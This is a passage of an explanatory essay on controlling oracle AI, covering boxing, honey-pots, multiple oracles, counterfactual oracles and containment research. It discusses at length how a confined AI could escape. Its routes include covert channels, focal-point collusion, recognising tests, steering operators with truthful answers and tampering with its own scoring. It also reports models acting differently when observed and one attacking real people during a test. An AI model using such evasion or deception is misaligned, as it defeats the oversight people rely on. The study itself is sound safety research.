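The methods in the article fall into three groups. Capability control limits what an AI can do, learn or output, motivational control shapes its goals, and the third group checks whether the oracle is behaving as intended. Bostrom kept the distinction between capability and motivation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of control fail differently. An AI can outwit a limit on its capabilities, whereas motivational control usually fails because the designers described the wrong goal, which the AI then pursues exactly as written.

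Physical isolation is the simplest form of capability control. Operators keep the computer off every network, shield it against radio signals, guard the room and control the power switch. These measures don't require them to understand how the AI reasons, and they work the same way whatever its goals are. The weaknesses are the covert channels that Lampson described and the people in the room, who make mistakes and can change their minds. The isolation must also have a gap to let the answers out. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that operators should always use physical methods, but that these alone can't make an oracle safe.

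Operators can also cap the length of answers or the number per day. Slowing the output gives people time to think and to consult each other, which Yudkowsky's gatekeepers could not do. The operators would also have to halt the computer while they read. Otherwise, if the oracle thinks a million times faster than they do, as in Vinge's house, a day between answers gives it the equivalent of about 2,700 years to compose the next one. Even with the computer halted, a single page could contain a threat, a bribe or a design that nobody fully understands. Shorter answers leave less room for these but are also less useful, and Yampolskiy's safe questions are an extreme case of this tradeoff.

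Resetting the oracle after each question prevents it from getting to know its operators or manipulating one of them over weeks. Because the oracle doesn't remember earlier sessions, the operators can also put the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes. However, they can't ask follow-up questions unless the oracle keeps some memory of the conversation. Resets also don't protect against an attack that fits into one session. If the oracle has a 1 per cent chance in each session of talking someone into a dangerous act, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 sessions.

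### Virtual worlds

Chalmers had recommended virtual worlds for observing early AIs. Operators could also use a virtual world to control an oracle. The AI would take the simulation for reality, its goals would concern things inside it, and questions would seem to come from there too. If the AI tried to seize power, it would do so inside the simulation, and the attempt would warn the operators.

Useful questions, however, are about the real world. To get help with a real disease, the operators must put that disease into the simulation, and the more useful the simulation is, the more the AI can learn from it about the people who built it. But a simulation made with less effort will contain more of the design quirks that worried Chalmers.

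Once the AI suspects that its world is a simulation, it has a reason to please whoever is watching. Operators who then release it because it behaved well will be worse off than if they had never relied on the simulation. Armstrong and colleagues were blunter about this method than about most others, writing that the danger of naively relying on it "should be clear".

A more elaborate arrangement would nest one virtual world inside another, so that an AI that broke out of the inner world would find itself in the outer one. The AI could never be certain that it had reached the real world, and might behave well in case someone was still watching. But this doubt can also make an AI more dangerous, because it may see no reason to avoid harming people it believes are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a language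 model, during a test of hacking skills, tried to attack real people whom it had wrongly described as simulated.

### Changing what the oracle wants

Everything so far assumes that the AI may want to escape. Motivational control is an attempt to remove that desire. An oracle seems a good candidate for this, because its job is so limited that its goals might be simple too.

The designers could write rules about space and time that restrict the oracle's goals to what happens inside its box before a set date. The oracle would then have nothing to gain from controlling the rest of the world. Space and time, unlike harm or happiness, seem like things a programmer could define exactly. Armstrong and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this approach, and thought a few good ideas might make such restrictions precise enough to code rigorously.

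Two difficulties remain even if the code is perfect. First, the inside of the box depends on the outside. The computer needs electricity and cooling, and people outside can switch it off, so an AI that cares only about the inside still has a motive to protect itself against them. This is the same as Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Second, an answer is itself an effect on the outside world. A rule that forbids all outside effects also forbids answering, so the designers must make an exception for answers, and an oracle that wants to manipulate people can do so through its answers.

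Training by feedback avoids the need to write down a goal. People rate the oracle's answers, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the high ratings. The method suits an oracle because people can judge each answer before acting on it. But a system whose goal is true answers and one whose goal is high ratings will behave much the same while people control the ratings. Their behavior differs once the system can influence the raters or take over the rating mechanism. A confined oracle may have no opportunity to do either, so even after years of excellent answers, its makers could not tell which kind of system they had built.

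Another idea is to make the oracle's goals depend on human survival without defining what a human is. The designers would choose a quantity that would collapse if people died out, such as the number of phone calls made each day, and give the oracle the goal of maintaining it. The number of calls tracks human survival well at present, but machines could call each other, and a powerful AI might find that easier than looking after several billion people. Combining many such measures makes this substitution harder, but it also makes it harder for the designers to check that the combination still requires living people. Even a measure that nobody can fake would allow a future in which people survive but are miserable.

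A high discount rate would make the oracle strongly favour immediate outcomes. If the value it places on an outcome halves with each hour of delay, an outcome a week (168 hours) away counts for 2⁻¹⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹, of the same outcome now. Such an oracle would give up almost any long-term scheme, the kind people would find hardest to detect, for a slightly better result today.

Impatience also makes the AI almost indifferent to later harm. If the quickest route to a good result this hour causes a disaster next month, the AI gives the disaster almost no weight. It would still have an incentive to take over quickly, and could have one to take over slowly if doing so sacrificed nothing in the meantime, since a discount factor of 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ is still more than zero. Impatience is a particular problem in an oracle, because people who ask for a ten-year forecast want a system that aims to be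 right, and this one would aim only for a good reaction in the next few hours.

Armstrong and colleagues thought motivational control could be promising, but that nobody could use it until researchers understood AI motivation better. They also thought many motivational methods work better on an AI that is already boxed, which is a good argument for combining motivational control with boxing. Armstrong later did more work on another motivational method, utility indifference, which aims to make an AI unconcerned about whether a particular event happens.

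### A thousand correct answers

Operators also need to find out whether these measures are working, and the obvious way is to test the oracle on questions whose answers they can verify. Medicine has a simple rule for interpreting a perfect score. If surgeons report no complications in *n* operations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) describe this rule, which holds for *n* above about 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, gives the example of 1,000 patients, for whom the limit is 0.3 per cent.

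The rule assumes that an oracle answers falsely with probability *p*, independently each time, so it passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* consistent with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence. For *n* = 1,000, that is 0.00299, or just under 0.3 per cent.

An oracle that lies once in every 10,000 answers has about a 90.5 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 checks. If the operators initially thought the oracle was equally likely to be such a liar or perfectly honest, a perfect score should lower their estimate that it is a liar only from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

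| Random checks, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that a one-in-10,000 liar passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

About 30,000 checks would therefore catch this oracle in a lie 95 per cent of the time. That is a lot of work if each check requires an experiment, but it is possible. A bigger weakness is the assumption that lies occur at random. A deceptive oracle would lie only when it benefits from doing so and nobody can check the answer. Suppose one question in ten is impossible to check, and the oracle lies on one in a hundred of those. It then lies once in 1,000 answers overall, but no check would catch it. The average error rate is also the wrong measure for such an oracle, because it may need only one well-timed lie to achieve its aim.

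Operators can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of real answers afterwards. There are then no separate test questions for the oracle to recognise, though it can still recognise questions whose answers people have no means of checking.

Developers of language models have the same difficulty with scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noted that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They proposed estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad output, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. Their forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, so it helps more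 with rare accidents than with an oracle that waits for the right question before misbehaving.

### Honey-pots

A honey-pot is a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a network connection seemingly left open by mistake. If the AI uses it, the operators discover its aim and shut the AI down. Operators use test questions to find false answers and honey-pots to detect an aim to escape, which an oracle could have even if all its answers were true.

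Honey-pots can also deter an AI that never touches one. Suppose that 99 of every 100 apparent openings are traps and the AI can't tell which one is real. Trying an opening gives it a 1 per cent chance of escaping and a 99 per cent chance of being caught, so it should try only if the gain from escaping is more than 99 times the loss from being caught. If it can recognise 90 per cent of the traps and never mistakes the real opening for one, about ten unrecognised traps remain for each real opening, and the gain needs to be only about ten times the loss.

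An oracle may also lose very little by getting caught if its operators will soon reset it anyway. Resets and honey-pots therefore work against each other to some extent, at least with an AI that cares about its own continuation.

If an AI leaves every honey-pot alone, it may be harmless, or it may have recognised the traps. This worry used to be theoretical, but *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that leading language models often recognise tests and may behave differently when they believe someone is observing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the AI company Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, internal readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect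 a substantive choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 per cent. As cheema complained, Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the figures don't show that the model would have behaved worse unobserved.

Test designers can make their traps more realistic. Some now replay records of real use and add the test at the end. An oracle's operators could similarly hide a honey-pot in an ordinary working session, but they would have to keep producing traps that a system cleverer than they are could not recognise.

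### Asking several oracles

An oracle may lie, so operators could ask several the same question and compare the answers. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so oracles that lie for separate reasons will tend to give different false answers, and the disagreement will alert the operators.

The oracles must not communicate, but even complete isolation may not prevent collusion. People who can't talk to each other often coordinate by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two strangers who have to meet in a city may both go to the main station. Two oracles with similar goals could likewise each work out which false answer the other would give. The danger is greatest if they are copies of one system, because each can predict the other from what it would do itself. Oracles with different designs and conflicting goals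 would find it harder to coordinate, but the operators would have to build several superintelligences instead of one, each with its own risk of escape.

Oracles may make the same mistakes even without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

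The effect on a two-oracle check is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, wrote the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate rates of accepting false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each oracle accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent, and the second oracle catches nine tenths of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 per cent. At 0.26 it is 3.3 per cent.

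These two correlations are averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them by training classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict whether a claim was true. Choosing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another type of classifier, it raised them slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Variety among today's models is thus weak protection, and the accuracy of each judge mattered more.

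The same researchers found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the truth. The operator presents a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the check proves six shared errors and misses four. The check would never catch an oracle that lied on purpose, because the oracle would reject the true claim each time it accepted the false one.

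### Steering people with permitted answers

*Thinking inside the box* raises one objection throughout, and it counts against nearly every method in the paper. The oracle affects the world through what people do with its answers, so if it can predict what they will do, it can choose answers for their consequences. It could bribe or blackmail people, or gradually steer them towards releasing it without ever mentioning release, much as it could steer a laboratory with a series of yes/no answers.

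Suppose a government asks an oracle which of two industries to support. Both would produce the same growth, but one would also greatly expand computing, much of it controlled by people who want to give the oracle more freedom. The oracle recommends that one and gives sound reasons. It has said nothing false, so test questions won't expose it. It has not touched a honey-pot or used a covert channel, and an honest oracle might have given the same advice. The government would have no grounds for complaint even with a full record of the exchange.

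Human advisers also steer the people they advise. Ministers and company directors depend on experts who know more than they do and have interests of their own, and they cope by consulting rival experts and ignoring advice that looks self-serving. This works because the experts aren't much cleverer than the people they advise and can't see very far ahead. An oracle only slightly better than human experts might be manageable in the same way. The risk from a much more capable oracle depends on how predictable people and events are over months or years, which nobody knows.

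The objection also depends on the oracle having goals that reach beyond the answer. If it doesn't care what happens after it replies, its answers will still influence people, but it won't have chosen them to steer the world in a particular direction. The remaining danger is that people might ask it how to win a war or ruin a rival and get a good answer. Motivational control therefore offers more protection against steering than a stronger box does, although Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered it the family of methods least ready for use.

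### The two halves of the conclusion

Armstrong and colleagues called their review of the methods "a generally discouraging exercise". Apart from the physical precautions, they found the methods "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous". They hoped that even these negative results would protect people against false confidence. They also wanted a list of approaches to avoid, since it would narrow the search.

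Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless held that oracles are safer than unrestricted AI, and thought this a reason to direct research towards them. They blamed the poor state of control methods partly on neglect, since AI control had received little of the long study and practical refinement behind other control systems, and they expected a lot of progress for relatively little effort. They did not go as far as advising anyone to build an oracle and trust it, and they ended the article hoping only that superhuman AI may prove "potentially survivable".

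Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's main argument for oracles is that the problems of accuracy and containment are strictly simpler than the general problem of AI safety. This seems right. Anyone who could make an unconfined AI safe could get a safe oracle by telling that AI only to answer questions, while a safe oracle might become dangerous once someone gave it a robot body. The oracle's designers can also box, reset and test it, and most of these methods make no sense for an unconfined AI. But accuracy and containment may still be too hard to solve in time.

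Armstrong covered much of the same ground in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). He warned that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and that they might become dependent on the oracle. A trap could be a blueprint with a hidden function that no engineer notices. Dependence requires no deception, because people will gradually hand over decisions to an oracle that is right year after year once they no longer see any point in disagreeing with it. They may then be unable to switch it off without great loss.

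Armstrong also makes a stronger claim in the companion paper, where he writes that oracles are strictly safer than general AIs and that designers can add many further precautions. The abstract of the joint article says only that an oracle "might be safer". If the AI and the people around it are otherwise the same, Armstrong must be right, since a free AI can give every answer that a confined one can and do other things too. But people would probably treat the two differently. A government that would never release a superintelligence might well agree to ask one for advice, and would then face risks that it would have avoided by leaving the machine switched off.

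## Oracles designed to have no reason to manipulate

Most of the methods in *Thinking inside the box* try to stop an oracle from acting in ways that would benefit it. Armstrong also worked on removing the benefit. He described one way to do this in 2010, before that paper appeared, and by 2017 he and Xavier O'Rourke had developed two oracle designs that they called safe and useful.

### Utility indifference

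In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would first have to take control of the detonator or the person, which would hardly slow a superintelligence down. But if the AI valued being blown up as highly as succeeding in its plan, it would have no reason to take control of either, because the extra step would give the plan more ways to fail, and the person could still destroy it.

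The designers can't simply write in these values by hand, because they would need to know how much the AI gains from defecting. If they knew that, Armstrong pointed out, they would remove the gain instead. His method ties the explosives to a random event *X*, ideally a quantum measurement, which almost always comes out as 1 and sets them off. The AI's utility function *u* gives every possible world a value. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, and let *U*(*E*₀) be their average value when *X* = 0 and *U*(*E*₁) their average value when *X* = 1. The designers replace *u* with a new function *v*, which differs from *u* only in worlds where *X* = 1. There,

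*v*(*ω*) = *u*(*ω*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

Suppose a plan is worth 100 to the AI if the explosives fail and 0 if they go off. The adjustment adds 100 if they go off, so the plan is worth 100 either way, and the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion. Armstrong proved that this holds generally, up to the moment of the measurement.

LessWrong readers looked for loopholes in Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. One suggested that an agent indifferent to dying could buy a lottery ticket and arrange its own death if it lost, so that only the winning worlds would count. Armstrong answered that the adjustment compares only worlds with the same history up to *X*. By then the agent has already lost the lottery in both worlds, so it values dying exactly as much as surviving without the prize.

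Another reader raised a more serious objection. The adjusted AI behaves as if it were certain that the explosives will fail, but it still has reason to hide its plans from the person with the detonator, who might also cut the power. Armstrong conceded that indifference to the explosives might then help little, though the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time. He had also warned in the report that a self-modifying AI could keep the adjustment while undermining its purpose, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

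In the same discussion, Armstrong mentioned that the idea could also be used with oracles. An oracle's answers could pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them before anyone reads them, which would let designers make the oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people, since such agents can have a motive to manipulate what they learn. He returned to oracles two years later.

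### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (which first appeared as *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*), Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle. They assumed that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that its box is perfect, but that at least one of its possible answers, *e*, would lead people to release it. They also assumed that escape brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will answer *e* to any question.

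Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this motive, but also any motive to answer well. The counterfactual oracle restores the second motive by means of occasional erasures. The operators ask for a forecast *o* of some measurable quantity *F*. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero, its episode ends, and people read the forecast only after that. Occasionally a random event *E*, the erasure, hides the forecast from everyone for good. An automated system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

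*R* = *I_E* · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I_E* is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

*S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of *F*. Armstrong and O'Rourke build such rules from any strictly convex, differentiable function *g*, as *S_g*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². Nobody reads *o* in an erasure, so the oracle can't influence *F* through its answer, and maximizing the expected score means minimizing the expected squared error. The best forecast is therefore *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* when nobody sees the answer.

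Suppose an oracle forecasts a share's price a week from now, and the system erases the forecast with a probability of 1 per cent. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will be £94 or £114 with equal probability, an average of £104. If people read it, they trade on it, and the average becomes £54 plus half the forecast, with the same spread. But a forecast of zero starts a panic that destroys the company and sends the price to exactly zero. The oracle's score is 1,000 minus the square of its error in pounds.

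| Forecast | Average price once people have read it | Expected reward if people read every forecast and all are scored | Expected reward of the counterfactual oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £104 | £106 | 896 | 9.00 |
| £108 | £108 | 900 | 8.84 |
| £0 | £0 | 1,000 | −99.16 |

An oracle scored on every forecast does best by forecasting £0 and ruining the company, because that is the only way to be exactly right. The counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting £104, for an expected reward of 0.01 × 900 + 0.99 × 0 = 9. The second term, which covers the forecasts people read, is zero whatever the oracle says, so it gains nothing from a forecast that would make its readers release it. Forecasting £0 would greatly reduce the first term, because no one reads an erased forecast and panics, so the price still averages £104. The erasure rate changes the size of these rewards but not their order,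 so £104 would still be the best answer if only one forecast in 10,000 were erased.

The erasure rate does matter for learning, because the oracle gets useful feedback only from erasures. If it made one forecast a week and 1 per cent were erased, it would get a scored example about every two years. The operators can speed this up by asking about many shares at once, because one erasure can cover any number of questions.

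Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts, but not on the forecasts people read. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people have read the prediction.

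### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward after people have read its answer, so it still has a motive to influence them. Its safety comes from a list *L* of permitted answers, which the operators choose to exclude any that might lead to its release. The list resembles Yampolskiy's restriction to a few options, but it doesn't require that a human could have found the answer unaided.

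If *L* is a list of companies and the question is whose share will do best next week, the reward could be

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

The operators can also ask questions with no exact measure of success. To find out which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judgement can be entirely subjective, but it would be wise not to tell the judges which project the oracle chose, since its reputation could influence them.

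This design suits questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. A question fails this test if naming an unlikely option makes that option likely. For example, a hundred small companies might have equally good prospects, and a recommendation might attract enough buyers to make any of them the week's winner. The oracle would be right whichever company it named, so it would be choosing the winner instead of predicting it.

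Operators limited to short lists of answers may also be tempted to combine answers from several oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when people read it and release them.

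### Tampering with the erasure and the score

The counterfactual oracle has a motive to influence the erasure, though none to influence its readers. In the share example, its expected reward is 900 if the forecast is erased and zero if it is read. If it could raise the erasure rate from 1 to 100 per cent, its overall expected reward would rise from 9 to 900. It can't do this through its answer as long as the random process doesn't depend on the answer, but a covert channel to the hardware might make it possible. Armstrong's adjustment from 2010 would remove the motive if the oracle received, for each read forecast, the reward it had expected from an erasure. The expected reward for an honest forecast would then be 900 at any erasure rate. But this requires access to the oracle's own expectations, which is much harder to arrange than a fixed reward of zero.

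The oracle must also be unable to predict which answers the system will erase. If it could predict that people would read a particular answer, every answer it could give would receive zero reward, and it would have no incentive to answer truthfully.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the comments on Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, that a sufficiently capable oracle could attack the physical machine that produces its score. Turner wrote that making this machine very hard to hack "runs into the same problems as boxing". Wei Dai replied that a system that stores the answer and compares it with an independently recorded result offers much less to attack than one that scores the oracle after people have acted on its advice. But Dai acknowledged that this leaves the same doubt as training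 by human ratings, since the oracle may aim only to reduce the error the machine reports. Even an oracle that aims to reduce its true error could gain by breaking out and changing the result it has to predict. The counterfactual oracle therefore still needs a strong box, which Armstrong and O'Rourke had assumed from the start.

Automated scoring works well for share prices, which a computer can look up. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is much more expensive to score, because after each erasure someone has to run the trial without having seen the forecast. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question in the meantime, or the first may predict what happens after people read the second one's answer.

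Written answers are even harder to score. Armstrong's 2019 *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either type of oracle. One entry proposed having a counterfactual oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum. After an erasure, a machine-learning model would compare the prediction with the posts people actually wrote. The entrant noted that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model, and that a cruder measure of similarity might then be necessary. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong judged that the best uses of a counterfactual oracle involved asking what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Such questions greatly widen what the oracle can do, but they make the score easier to manipulate.

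### Beyond the current episode

Both designs assume that the oracle cares only about its current reward. Otherwise it could spread a plan over many answers, as it could with Yampolskiy's yes/no questions. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* records Michaël Trazzi's objection that an intelligent oracle would expect an almost identical version of itself to face similar questions later. If it wanted that version to do well, it would again have a reason to escape. Commenters replied that designers choose what the oracle maximises and can limit this to the present reward.

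Designers can do that for a mathematical agent, but a trained network may acquire a different goal from the one its training rewards. Under Dai's post, the commenter Ofer described a training method that leaves a network unchanged when it succeeds and randomises it when it fails. A network that happened to make its future questions easier would tend to survive, even though each success or failure concerns a single episode. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms do not optimise across episodes, and Ofer agreed that the argument did not apply to gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The researcher Evan Hubinger thought such networks could still arise if they were simpler or easier for training to find. Nobody in the exchange had a reliable test for this.

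Trazzi also worried that an untrained oracle, still answering more or less at random, might stumble on a message that persuades people to release it. This seems much less serious, because random text is very unlikely to persuade anyone, and the operators can wait to read the answers until the oracle has learned to forecast.

An oracle with no reason to manipulate anyone can still pass on a message from something that does. Another entry in *Contest* asked the operators to promise that, after an erasure, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle's task was to predict that message. Participants in the discussion pointed out that a hostile AI that took over during that week could write the message itself, and an honest oracle would deliver it to people in the world where no erasure happened. If the operators also used oracles during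 that week, a message could travel back step by step from much further ahead. Participants proposed that after an erasure the operators should stop using oracles for as long as the forecast covers. This would stop messages from passing back through a series of forecasts, but an AI that took over within the period of a single forecast could still send one.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

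The oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This is useful for warnings. If an oracle predicts that a dam will fail when nobody sees the forecast, engineers who do see it can repair the dam and prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. The paper proposes a version of the oracle in which answers are erased only in the world model it uses for planning. Its users would never lose an answer, but without real erasures they could not directly check how well the model describes a world without answers.

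Investors have the opposite problem, since they need to know the price after everyone has read the forecast. They could correct for the forecast's effect on the price if they knew its size, as in the example with 26 companies, but in a real market they generally won't know it.

An alternative is to ask for a self-confirming prediction, one that is still right after people have read it. In the share example, £108 and £0 are both self-confirming. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong explained why he distrusted such predictions. A donor writes a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead adds a pound to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The original £1,000,000 does not affect the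 result in either case.

Real donors don't behave like this, and Armstrong accepted that most forecasts change behaviour only slightly. He was more concerned about forecasts that give people a new idea. The owner of a profitable company who hears that next year's profit will be zero may give up and close it. In another example, an AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. The owner decodes the message, builds a superintelligence and earns exactly that amount. An AI could arrive at this forecast by searching widely enough for accurate predictions, even if it had no goal of bringing a superintelligence into existence.

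*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a way to prevent some forecasts from affecting whether they come true. For example, a government asks how many Covid-19 cases there will be if it imposes social distancing and how many if it doesn't, rather than just how many there will be. If the forecast affects infections only by changing this decision, each conditional forecast has a single correct value that publication does not change. This condition is hard to meet, because the public also reads forecasts and may stay at home without an order.

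*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies another motive to manipulate, which arises when predictors make conditional forecasts. A predictor can misreport what would follow from one action to steer people towards another. The paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each earns its own score minus its rival's, neither benefits from an action that makes the world easier for both to predict. This doesn't help if the predictors have other goals.

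### Keeping the motive from forming

A more recent research programme, Scientist AI, also uses the idea of an answer that nobody reads. It aims to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, suggests asking such a system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence on reality. The paper notes that if this assumption contradicts everything in the system's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. The original design avoids this problem by actually erasing some answers.

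In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrasted earlier attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence with their own approach, which is to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences. Training uses a fixed set of data, and the system is not rewarded or penalized for anything that happens after it publishes a prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly scored their oracle only in episodes where no one read its answers, so that readers' reactions could not affect its score.

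Bengio and colleagues proved that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, at any given level of error, and *C*_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R*_shell is one in a million and training increases the share at most tenfold, the probability is at most one in 100,000. The proof does not show that either number is small in practice. They argue that both should be, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training gives no signal that favours them. This argument is plausible for a system trained as they describe, but it gives little reason to trust one that has also learned from people's reactions to its answers.

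Their predictor can forecast the effects of publishing each possible answer. When several answers would confirm themselves, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposed such a rule, on the grounds that a forecast that ignores its own publication "describes the wrong world". In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and the answer influences her investors. Announcing 10 per cent would make 10 per cent correct, and the same goes for 80 and 90 per cent, so an oracle that picks one of these numbers sets the company's chances of success.

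Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of values chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. Under certain conditions, the set is the range from what would happen without an answer to the point people would reach by repeatedly asking and reacting. For the share, this would be £104 to £108, provided that publishing a range moves the price no further than the single forecasts within it would. The founder's chance without an answer is 40 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent she would need to reach the better outcomes, so the smallest consistent set includes 10 per cent and leaves out 80 and 90. Heitzig also offers a wider version that includes all three.

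The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it relies on honest estimates of how people would react to every answer the oracle might have given. Only the estimate for the answer it actually gives can be checked against what happens, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the other answers as an open question.

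## A container for testing: the work of Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box so that they could study the oracle inside it. A year earlier, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had asked in *The AGI Containment Problem* how to build one. Developers would use it to test a new system until they understood what they had made, rather than to keep a finished superintelligence for consultation.

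Some commentators were reassured that people can stop a program by cutting the power. Babcock and colleagues replied that an AGI that understands its situation may find ways round this, and described containment as the problem of keeping the off switch working. They thought existing measures, including Yampolskiy's own, were too demanding for a competitive project to adopt, and wanted to know whether less demanding ones could still reduce the risk.

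In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy agreed with Vinge and Yudkowsky that containment is "not a long-term solution", and called it a tool for developing AGIs with more robust safety properties. They named two such properties. Value learning means programming an AGI to learn and further human values. Corrigibility means programming it to help its creators find and fix its bugs, or at least not to resist their attempts. An AGI with both properties would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try.

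Containing a system for testing avoids some of the older objections. Vinge's prisoner has years to influence the jailers, and Chalmers's argument concerns an AI++, whereas a laboratory only has to hold an early system until its experiments end. But someone has to decide when that is, and neither paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy sets a standard for letting a system out.

### From a high score to an escape

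The 2016 paper illustrates the danger with an AGI about as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. The story has five steps:

1. The AGI explores the game thoroughly and discovers bugs. To the AGI they are simply part of how its world works.
2. It uses a bug to run its own code on the game console, and sets its score to 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion), which the paper gives as the largest number that fits in the score field.
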